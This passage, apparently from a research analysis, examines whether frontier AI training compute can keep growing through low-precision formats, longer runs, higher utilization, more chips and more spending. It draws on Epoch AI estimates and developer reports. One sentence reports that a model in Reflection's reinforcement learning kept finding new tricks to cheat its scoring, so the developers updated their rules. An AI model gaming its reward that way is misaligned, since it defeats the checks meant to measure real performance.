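Small loss gaps matter because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If loss fell with the twentieth root of compute, closing a 1 percent gap would take 22 percent more compute. In *Format-Aware Fusion*, one 4-bit method was 1.98 times as fast as BF16 but ended with a loss 2.11 percent higher. Closing that gap would take 52 percent more compute, reducing the net gain to about 1.3x. A slower method that kept four blocks in BF16 was 1.44 times as fast and ended 0.87 percent higher, for a net gain of about 1.2x. The exponent is only an illustration, and the methods ranked differently on benchmarks than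 on training loss, but the useful gain is probably smaller than the gain in speed.

Some developers haven't switched to lower-precision training. Reflection trained Beam mainly in BF16 on GB300s, although those chips are nominally six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. It used 8-bit and 4-bit formats to serve the finished model.

### Which peak to use for MFU

Narrower formats make utilization figures easy to misread. The same runs in *Format-Aware Fusion* look very different depending on the peak used:

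| Training method | Tokens per second per chip | MFU, BF16 peak | MFU, 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 44% | does not apply |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 64% | 16% |
| Custom MXFP4 code | 37,200 | 86% | 22% |

The last column assumes a 4-bit peak four times as high as the BF16 peak. The custom code uses less than a quarter of that 4-bit peak, although it appears to have almost no room left to improve when utilization is measured against the BF16 peak. A faster 4-bit run could even exceed 100 percent of the BF16 peak.

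An estimate of future growth has to measure utilization against the same peak throughout. If an analyst measures MFU against the BF16 peak, a switch to 4 bits appears as higher utilization, and adding a separate gain for the number format would count it twice. If the analyst uses the 4-bit peak, the format raises peak throughput fourfold but utilization falls. With the custom MXFP4 code, it falls from 44 to 22 percent, so the net gain is 4 × 22/44, or about twofold. Multiplying a fourfold format gain by the 2.3-fold gain from raising BF16 utilization to 100 percent would give more than ninefold, which a 4-bit run could reach only at 100 percent utilization.

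### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods raise effective compute without changing the number of operations in a given run, so they do not add training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can reduce the pretraining compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. (The $200 million is an illustrative figure for GPT-4.5 and is lower than the estimate above.) The developer gets the same capabilities for about a ninth of the spending and uses less training compute.

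Methods for stable 4-bit training are a borderline case between compute growth and algorithmic progress, since they are algorithms that let chips do more operations per second. Their benefit already appears in training compute, so counting it again as algorithmic progress would be a mistake. Synthetic data raises a similar problem. When a large model writes training data for a smaller one, Epoch asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

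Algorithmic progress may continue for a long time, but it can't keep training compute growing once the other sources run out. Number formats can't sustain that growth for long either, because a twofold gain from 4-bit training, close to the best measured result, would supply only six months of growth at fourfold a year.

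## How much longer runs and higher utilization could still add

How much run length or utilization could still grow depends on its current value and its maximum. The debate over the nine-month limit is about the maximum run length, but the current run length is just as uncertain.

### The trend in run length

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. The estimate uses 38 models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch also drew many random pairs of a trend line and a limit on run length from its estimates, then calculated when each trend would reach its limit. The median date was May 2027, and 90 percent of the dates fell between August 2025 and September 2029.

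If frontier runs lengthen by 1.4x a year until they reach 8.6 months in May 2027, they should take roughly seven months now, in October 2026, and should have taken roughly four months in early 2025. The early 2025 figure fits OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that February, since the midpoint of Epoch's range for its run length is 122 days. If runs have stayed on this trend since then, developers can lengthen them by only another 1.2x before they reach the limit.

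In 2024, Epoch AI had found a slower trend when it examined whether training compute could keep growing at its usual pace until 2030. Run length had increased by 20 percent a year since 2010 among notable models, a broader group than frontier language models. At that rate, runs would become three times as long by 2030. Epoch assumed they would last two to nine months and thought runs of more than a year unlikely.

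### Documented runs of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent runs come from developers well behind the frontier. Besides the run for Reflection's Beam, they include those for MAI-Base-1, a sparse model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), and for a 70-billion-parameter model described in *Apertus* (2025). *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Agora* (2026) cover much smaller projects.

| Model and stage | Run length | Chips |
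|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining | 21.9 days | 6,144 |
| Beam, main reinforcement learning run | about 4 weeks | about 10,500 |
| MAI-Base-1, pretraining | about 21 days | about 8,000 |
| Apertus 70B, pretraining | about 90 days (estimate) | 4,096 |
| EngGPT2, longest stage | about 23 days | up to 512 |
| EngGPT2, post-training | about 10 days | 16–64 |
| Pluralis-8B, the model in *Agora* | 40 days | varied |

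Two of these lengths are estimates. The 21 days for MAI-Base-1 come from Microsoft's figures of 51 hours of overhead and 90.0 percent goodput, which imply a run of about 510 hours. The 90 days for Apertus are its developers' estimate of how long training would realistically take on a cluster that already worked properly. The main Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours, or 61 days on 4,096 chips, but that figure excludes failures and downtime.

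All of these runs are far shorter than seven months and far smaller than frontier runs. Pretraining MAI-Base-1 took about $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a little over 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute. The Pluralis-8B run, which anyone could join with their own hardware, lasted almost twice as long as Beam's pretraining but used less than a hundredth of the compute. A developer with few chips may need a long run to train even a small model, so run lengths from one group of developers are a poor guide to another's.

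Beam's reinforcement learning took longer than its pretraining. Reflection had reason to continue because, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model kept improving as reinforcement learning compute increased, with no sign of a plateau. Microsoft AI describes the gains from its own reinforcement learning as log-linear, which means roughly that each doubling of training adds the same amount to the score. On a fixed number of chips, extending a run from four weeks to eight would then help as much as extending it from two weeks to four.

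Longer tasks also make reinforcement learning harder to speed up. Beam's median attempt at a task took about 12 minutes, but around one training step in five included an attempt that took more than six hours. Adding chips lets a developer run more attempts at once but doesn't make any single attempt much shorter.

However, more reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen the run. Microsoft trained three specialist models (for scientific reasoning, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety) and then combined them into a single model. Reflection combined two specialists. A developer can train specialists in parallel, which adds compute without adding calendar time.

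### What closed developers disclose

The companies with the largest runs publish much less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on details about its predecessor and on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as "often vague". That total doesn't determine the run's length, which would be about 102 days with 100,000 chips throughout or 51 days with 200,000.

Grok 4's utilization is also uncertain. Dividing Epoch's estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by the model's chip-hours gives about 565 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 57 percent of an H100's BF16 peak or 29 percent of its FP8 peak. Utilization of 57 percent would be higher than any measured value for large runs, while 29 percent would be unremarkable. Both inputs are estimates that depend on assumptions about how xAI trained the model, so the result is not a measurement.

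Even exact start and end dates could mislead, because a pause would look like extra training time. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. A pause of that length would make a 13-week run 15 percent longer and lower its average utilization from start to finish by 13 percent, leaving training compute unchanged.

### How the limit moves with algorithmic progress

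The table varies the rate of algorithmic progress, the main input to the run-length limit, and keeps price-performance growth at 1.35x a year. The 3x rate is Epoch AI's central estimate, and 2x and 6x are the ends of its interval. The 16x rate is hypothetical and far above that interval.

| Algorithmic progress | Limit | When the 1.4x trend reaches it | Headroom from 3 months | Headroom from 7 months |
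|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 12.1 months | May 2028 | 4.0x | 1.7x |
| 3x a year | 8.6 months | May 2027 | 2.9x | 1.2x |
| 6x a year | 5.7 months | early 2026 | 1.9x | 0.8x |
| 16x a year | 3.9 months | around the start of 2025 | 1.3x | 0.6x |

Headroom below 1 means runs are already longer than the model recommends. At 6x a year, frontier runs on the 1.4x trend would have passed the limit in early 2026, before anyone outside the companies could have noticed. The penalty for exceeding the limit would be modest. Even at 16x a year, a seven-month run would yield 81 percent as much effective compute as a 3.9-month run with the same budget and finishing date.

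A single breakthrough doesn't justify a rate like 16x, because the rate in the model has to continue from year to year and a breakthrough is a one-time jump. Such a jump can still be large. Epoch estimates that reasoning methods reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given result roughly tenfold.

An estimate of progress also depends on whose progress it measures. Suppose a leading developer reaches some level of performance, and another reaches the same level a year later with a sixteenth of the compute. This is catch-up progress, and it can be faster than progress at the frontier. The second developer knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on answers written by the first developer's model, while the leading developer has no stronger model to imitate. Microsoft, which avoided training on other companies' models, acknowledges that imitation is a faster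 way to acquire abilities.

Another reason for caution is Microsoft's finding that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as the compute budget grows. Microsoft therefore tested each change on increasingly large models before adopting it. A method that saves a small developer 80 percent of its compute may save a frontier developer much less. Since the nine-month limit concerns frontier runs, basing it on a catch-up rate would probably make it too short.

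The limit on run length also depends on whether developers can apply new methods during a run. Microsoft made no manual changes to its configuration during the main pretraining run of MAI-Base-1. Reflection, by contrast, changed the mix of training tasks five times during Beam's reinforcement learning, added harder programming tasks when the run was 83 percent complete, and updated its rules against cheating as the model found new tricks. Reinforcement learning therefore seems easier to improve during a run, at least in data and scoring, although the architecture stays the same. As reinforcement learning takes up more of each run, the limit may rise somewhat.

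### Where utilization stands

Utilization in the recent runs was mostly about 20 percent of the BF16 peak or a little lower. Microsoft sustained an MFU above 20 percent, even though it did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit format. With 90 percent goodput, 20 percent utilization averages 18 percent over the total wall-clock time, compared with about 13 percent for Beam's pretraining. *Apertus* gives a training compute of $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Over the estimated 90 days on 4,096 chips, that is 21 percent of the peak, assuming each chip has the BF16 peak of an H100.

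Microsoft's experience suggests that raising these figures is hard. The company made more than twenty improvements to its software and low-level code over several generations of the model. These kept MFU above 20 percent as the model became larger and more complicated, which means much of the engineering went into preventing a decline. Microsoft also gave up some speed so that two runs with the same setup would produce exactly the same model, which makes errors easier to find.

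Other evidence also suggests room for improvement. In the longest stage of *EngGPT2*, MFU averaged 21 percent but reached 31 percent in the most efficient parts. Llama 3.1 405B averaged about 35 percent over its total wall-clock time, although it was a dense model trained on older chips. To average 30 percent over wall-clock time, a future run would need an MFU of about 33 percent and the 92 percent goodput that Reflection achieved near the end of Beam's pretraining, which seems achievable with good engineering.

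The later stages of training lower average utilization. In *EngGPT2*, MFU fell from 21 percent to 14 percent in training on long texts, 8 percent in midtraining, and well below 10 percent in post-training. These were small jobs, some on only a few dozen chips, but Beam's utilization also dropped after pretraining. If chip-hours were split as in Beam's training, utilization of 20 percent in pretraining and 10 percent in reinforcement learning would average about 13 percent.

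### The combined headroom

The combined headroom from longer runs and higher utilization is the product of the two. The cases below hold the number of chips and their peak throughput constant. They assume the developer can spare the same chips for the whole of a longer run, which also raises the run's allocation share. Utilization is averaged over the run's full wall-clock time and measured relative to peak BF16 throughput.

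| Case | Run length | Utilization | Combined | Equivalent growth at 4.17x a year | Average over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling utilization | 7 to 8.6 months (1.2x) | 20% to 13% (0.65x) | 0.8x | none | 0.96x a year |
| Low | 7 to 8.6 months (1.2x) | 20% to 20% (1x) | 1.2x | under 2 months | 1.04x a year |
| Central | 3 to 9 months (3x) | 20% to 30% (1.5x) | 4.5x | 13 months | 1.35x a year |
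| High | 3 to 15 months (5x) | 20% to 40% (2x) | 10x | 19 months | 1.58x a year |

The central case lengthens training runs from three months to nine. Three months is close to the estimate for Apertus and to the 78 days that Llama 3.1 405B probably took, and nine months is Epoch AI's rounded limit. The case's total gain of 4.5x would equal about one year of training compute growth at Epoch's historical rate of 4.17x a year. Spread over five years, it would contribute 1.35x a year.

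Developers would probably need several years to obtain even that much, so the central case would support gradual growth rather than a sudden jump. If run length grows 1.4x a year, going from three months to nine takes 3.3 years. If utilization grows 1.1x a year, which is Epoch's uncertain estimate, going from 20 to 30 percent takes more than four years.

A three-month starting point also conflicts with Epoch's date of May 2027, because runs that lengthen by 1.4x a year from there wouldn't reach nine months until early 2030. The low case instead assumes the trend has held and starts at seven months, so longer runs could add almost nothing. GPT-4.5's training run took an estimated four months, which is between the two starting points, but that model was released more than a year and a half ago.

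The high case requires several things to go well. A 15-month run makes sense if developers can apply about half of the algorithmic progress made during training and wouldn't get better chips by waiting. Averaging 40 percent utilization over the full wall-clock time would mean running large sparse models about as efficiently as Meta ran Llama 3.1 405B when it was training without problems. The 10x already includes any gain from a narrower number format.

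If utilization falls because reinforcement learning uses hardware less efficiently, a modest increase in run length would not make up for the loss. If runs went from three months to nine, the same fall would still leave a gain of about 2x in training compute. Longer runs can therefore outweigh a decline in utilization, but only if runs are still well below the limit on their length.

The central case seems the most reasonable basis for planning, but its 4.5x estimate is quite uncertain, and a range of 1x to 10x would reflect that better. Even the top of that range equals only about 19 months of past growth.

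### What would narrow the estimate

Changing one input of the central case at a time shows where most of the uncertainty comes from.

| Change to the central case | Combined headroom |
|---|---|
| Runs now take 7 months | 1.9x |
| Runs now take 7 weeks, as Beam's main stages did | 8.4x |
| The limit is 5.7 months (algorithmic progress of 6x a year) | 2.9x |
| The limit is 12.1 months (algorithmic progress of 2x a year) | 6.0x |
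| Utilization falls to 13% | 2.0x |
| Utilization rises to 40% | 6.0x |

The remaining headroom depends most on how long current runs last. It is more than four times larger if they last seven weeks than if they last seven months, a difference equal to about one year of growth at the historical rate. Each developer already knows how long its last run took, although nobody can yet know how fast algorithms will improve or how efficient future clusters will be.

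A frontier developer could remove much of the uncertainty about its current run length and utilization by publishing the dates of its run, the chip-hours used, and the training compute. It would also have to name the chip and number format, and list pauses separately so that idle weeks aren't counted as training.

Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning would be even more useful, because they would show whether developers are lengthening both stages or mostly adding reinforcement learning, and how much this shift is lowering average utilization. For reinforcement learning, developers would also need to explain how they count operations, because generating attempts uses far more chips than updating the model. If one company counted only the updates and another also counted the operations used to generate text, they could report very different utilization for identical runs.

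Disclosure could show whether the frontier rate of algorithmic progress differs from the catch-up rate, though it can't settle the rate itself. Microsoft and Reflection both measure how much compute a new method saves by comparing it with the previous method at several model sizes. If frontier developers published such comparisons for successive generations of their own models, analysts could estimate progress without relying on lower-compute imitations of earlier systems. They would also need to know when each method became available, since the run-length model depends on how much a developer gains by waiting another month.

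## Whether more chips and more spending can carry growth alone

If run length and utilization both stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the combined peak throughput of the chips in a run. Taking the 1.53x a year that came from longer runs out of the historical 4.17x leaves about 2.7x. (The separately fitted trends for chip numbers and chip speed multiply to only 2.4x.)

### What the hardware has to supply

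To keep training compute growing 4.17x a year while chips get 1.41x faster each year, a developer has to multiply the number of chips in a run by 4.17/1.41, or about 3, every year. Historically, that number grew 1.69x a year. A developer that trains on 100,000 chips today would use about 480,000 in three years at the historical rate, but would need about 2.6 million at 3x a year.

Even the 3x depends on chips continuing to improve. If they stopped getting faster, the number of chips would have to grow by the full 4.17x. Faster chips are thus a third source of growth, separate from more chips and more money. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip shipped was about 1.2 times as powerful as a quarter earlier.

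Buyers pay for some of this extra speed, but on average most of it adds nothing to the price of a chip. If chips get 1.41 times faster each year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much performance, the price of a chip rises by a factor of 1.41/1.35, or about 4 percent a year.

A single new chip generation can bring a smaller gain in performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's chip production data, an NVIDIA A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, and the prices are $12,000 for the A100 and $25,000 for the H100. The H100 was therefore just over three times as powerful but cost 2.1 times as much, so a dollar bought only about 1.5 times the performance.

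The table shows how fast chip numbers and hardware spending per run must grow to reach different rates of compute growth if run length and utilization stay constant.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in chip numbers | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4x a year (past trends in chips and speed) | 1.7x | 1.8x |
| 2.7x a year (4.17x without longer runs) | 1.9x | 2.0x |
| 4.17x a year | 3.0x | 3.1x |
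| 5x a year (recent frontier language models) | 3.5x | 3.7x |

To keep up the historical pace, the hardware budget for the largest run must therefore roughly triple every year. If price-performance keeps improving at the 1.49x a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the budget would need to grow 2.8x a year.

### What developers spend, and on what

Total spending by the leading developers has been growing about that fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its own accounts show similar growth, with these costs rising 329 percent (4.3-fold) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*,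 which relays CNBC.

With price-performance improving by 1.35x a year, Anthropic's 4x spending growth would buy 5.4 times as much compute each year, well above the historical rate of 4.17x. OpenAI's 3x growth would buy about 4.1 times as much, just short of that rate. Both estimates are probably too high.

The conversions use purchase prices, but both companies mostly rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30 percent in 2026 as supply tightened. At prices 30 percent higher, tripling spending buys only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips. Long contracts reduce this effect. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but it ran short in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

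The bigger problem is that these totals include inference, which adds nothing to a training run. The 2026 figures don't separate it out.

OpenAI put about 74 percent of its compute spending into R&D in 2024. In 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while its total computing power more than quadrupled. If spending shares approximate compute shares, OpenAI's R&D compute grew only about threefold because R&D received a smaller share of the total.

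Anthropic has more room for R&D's share of its compute spending to fall. That share was 60 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If total compute spending then grew fourfold in a year, R&D spending would still grow by the required 3.1x as long as its share stayed above about 47 percent. But Anthropic bought its expensive short-term capacity to serve customers, which suggests that inference was growing quickly.

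Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for inference tokens is growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing 3–4x. Better efficiency helps. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, although the underlying computing power grew only 2.6x. But cheaper tokens don't necessarily free chips for training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is rising faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

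Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending isn't quite comparable either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company hosts its models, while OpenAI did not before 2026. The cloud company may also control that compute, which would prevent Anthropic from moving it to research.

So the 3x and 4x figures show that developers can raise money fast enough. They are weaker evidence about how fast training spending can grow, because a developer could quadruple its total compute spending while only doubling what it spends on its largest training run.

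### How fast supply is growing

The world's supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the leading developers' spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. The rate could also rise again with NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, for which NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales in the quarter ending in July 2026.

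The 2.5x growth already includes faster chips. If the average chip sold gets 1.41 times faster each year, the number sold grows by only about 1.8x a year. That is close to the historical growth in chips per run and well short of 3x.

The total stock of chips can grow at a different rate from yearly sales for a while, because each year's sales add to the chips already sold. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is enough chips to match one H100's peak throughput). That total had tripled during the year, so about 13.3 million of them were sold in 2025. If yearly sales grow 2.5x and nobody retires any chips, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, then approaches 2.5x growth per year.

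The computing power of the largest single data center has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is based on ten record-holding observations, and simulating errors in the data gave a range of 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

Part of this 3.3x annual growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's power capacity, which is 2.3x a year. Computing power per watt must therefore have improved by about 1.4x a year.

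Even the largest data center grows only 3.3x a year, too slowly to sustain 4.17x annual growth in training compute on its own. If training runs always used the same fraction of it, after three years they would have about half the compute that 4.17x growth would give. To keep pace, they would have to use a larger fraction of the data center or extend to other sites.

### Why growth might continue

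Revenue is rising fast enough to support much larger budgets. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, 3.5 times the $30 billion at the start of the year.

Developers also don't have to pay for everything upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing an infrastructure program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stops paying.

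The interest rates show how much lenders rely on that promise. The largest block of debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 percent, while a further $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 percent, partly because its holders are repaid last. Lenders were thus willing to take a direct risk on Anthropic for a higher interest rate. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

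Anthropic has already committed to more growth. According to Hindustan Times, it has about $895 billion in obligations, almost all for computing, and about $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months. If its spending grew 4x a year from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would spend roughly $100 billion over those 12 months, so it has already committed to about two thirds of that amount.

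Epoch AI projects that a data center at Cedar Rapids will reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, compared with 1.1 million for Colossus 2, the largest in 2026.

A developer that outgrows its largest site could also train across several connected sites. By Epoch's projections, three Amazon sites that Anthropic uses had a total of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in September 2026, including about 820,000 at the largest. Training on all three at once would give Anthropic 1.8 times the computing power of the largest alone, before any loss of utilization from the longer connections. Developers rarely train across sites today, though they have demonstrated it below frontier scale.

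That gain would cover only about five months of growth at 4.17x a year. Further gains would need still more sites, and their combined capacity can't exceed what the developer owns or rents.

### Longer lead times

Large projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait for compute, depending on how much it invests and what limits the project:

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
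|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch estimates from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Elsewhere in the analysis, it uses eight months as its central estimate and calls four months plausible.

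The effect on growth is easy to approximate. At a yearly growth factor $g$, a tenfold increase takes $1/\log_{10} g$ years. If each tenfold increase also brings an extra delay of $d$ years, growth slows to

$$10^{\,1/(1/\log_{10} g\; +\; d)}.$$

A four-month delay would reduce growth from 4.17x a year to 3.3x, an eight-month delay to 2.7x, and a one-year delay to 2.4x. The 2.7x rate happens to match the growth that remains when training runs stop getting longer.

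Epoch's own projection is more pessimistic. OpenAI's compute stock of over $15 billion, growing 2.2x a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times move that to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase in the stock would delay it by less than two years, but Epoch gets a longer delay by letting the lead times accumulate.

But a long lead time doesn't necessarily slow growth. A developer that knew in 2026 how much compute it would want in 2030 could order it right away and receive it on schedule. Epoch's argument assumes that investors wait until one generation of models has earned money before they pay for the next. Longer projects would then slow growth, but investors could lose much less time by committing early and accepting a larger risk.

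So far, AI companies haven't waited to expand. OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3x a year rather than the 2.2x Epoch projected. Anthropic raised money for its data centers before construction began and is using five sites at once, working with several developers that already had land, permits and power connections. Some projects also finish early. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, while a data center of that size typically takes about two years.

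New chip factories will be harder to speed up. Anthropic has committed $895 billion, more than the $300 billion at which Epoch expects new factories to become necessary, although it will spread the money over years and some will go to buildings and power. A factory that takes four or five years to build can't open by 2028 unless work has already begun.

Larger sites may also be slow to arrive. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, more than a year after Colossus 2 took the record. If Hyperion opens on time, the record will grow about 2.2x a year between July 2026 and January 2028. Epoch still expects the record to be back on its long-run trend by then, because Colossus 2 was ahead of that trend.

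### Who pays for the supply

The companies that build most data centers are spending close to what they can afford from their own operations. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) will make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, according to Axios, though some of that will go to leases, power contracts and maintenance rather than computing power. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital expenditures of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building.

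Hyperscaler capex has been rising by about 70 percent a year. With price-performance improving 1.35x a year, that buys 2.3 times as much new computing power each year, which is close to the measured 2.5x. For supply to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to triple its spending every year.

Epoch AI suggests that AI capex could reach $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1 percent of the world's yearly output. If it then tripled each year, it would reach $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, close to 9 percent of today's output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

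A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop compute from growing. If the industry had spent no more in 2026 than in 2025, the world's stock of computing power would still have nearly doubled, because new chips add to the old ones and provide more computing power per dollar. It would have grown another 1.6-fold in 2027 on the same budget.

### The share of world compute

Leading developers have been able to increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of its chips. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025. Its last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, which allows for the roughly three months chips take to go from sale to use.

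| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 22 percent. If chips take two quarters to enter use, only 12 million were running, and the three companies' share was about 30 percent. Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 30 percent.

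That leaves a lot of compute for them to acquire, but fast growth would use it up within a few years. In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

The limit would be reached sooner under the newer estimate of supply growth. If sales of computing power grow 2.5x a year, the two companies' share would rise from 20 percent at the end of 2025 to 30 percent a year later, 47 percent at the end of 2027 and 74 percent at the end of 2028. It would pass 100 percent during 2029, which is impossible. Well before then, they would have to outbid other AI developers, Google and Meta buying for their own products, and every other business that uses AI chips. They also compete with each other.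 Anthropic's agreement to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 raises Anthropic's share without increasing the world's supply of chips.

A single run is much further from its limit. Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours. World capacity averaged roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which supplied about 85 billion H100-hours, so Grok 4 used about 0.3 percent of a year's supply. If runs keep growing 4.17x a year while supply grows 2.5x, the largest run's share of that supply rises 1.67x a year. It would reach almost 4 percent after five years and about half after ten.

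A single training run could plausibly use four percent of world compute. A developer with a quarter of the world's chips would have to devote about 15 percent of its chip-hours to the run, somewhat more than OpenAI probably devoted to GPT-4.5. A run that used half of world compute would displace most other uses of AI, which makes it implausible.

A training run's share of the world's chip-hours is the developer's share of world compute multiplied by the fraction of its own chip-hours that the developer uses for the run. Neither can exceed 100 percent. A developer can raise both for several years, and its runs will grow faster than the world's supply while it does, but eventually they can grow only as fast as supply. If supply keeps growing 2.5x a year, training compute at constant utilization will also grow 2.5x a year in the long run.

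The limit on a developer's share therefore matters before the limit on a run's share. Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the chip supply, their fleets grow at the same rate as that supply.

### What to look for by 2028

The size of the largest training run would be the most direct evidence of whether more chips and spending can sustain growth on their own. By July 2028, three years after Grok 4's release, the largest run would use about $3.6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP if compute grew 4.17x a year, and about $1.0 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP if it grew 2.7x a year.

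If both runs lasted 100 days and used each chip as productively as Grok 4 did, the larger would need about 7.4 million H100-equivalents and the smaller about 2.1 million. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million would be enough for the smaller run but only half of what the larger one needs. To stay on the historical trend in mid-2028, a developer would therefore have to train across several sites, use its chips more productively, or train for about twice as long.

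A run near $3.6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would favor the view that chips and spending can carry growth, as long as it was no longer than earlier runs. A nine-month run of that size would be weaker evidence, since much of its compute would come from the extra months. Other developments would also support that view:

- A developer trains a frontier model across several distant sites with little loss of utilization.
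- Sales of computing power grow faster than 3x a year once Rubin chips enter the figures.
- Spending on R&D compute, reported separately from inference, grows by at least 3x a year.

The opposing view would gain support if Cedar Rapids and Hyperion opened a year late, or if capex levelled off after the hyperscalers' spending overtook their cash flow. It would also gain support if the largest training runs in mid-2028 used around $10^{28}$ FLOP, unless developers had enough chips for larger runs but chose to use them for reinforcement learning experiments or inference.

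If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute again in 2027 while the world's supply grows 2.5x, they will have done so by taking a larger share of it, which they can't do for much longer. Fourfold growth in the world's supply would be much stronger evidence that the trend can last.
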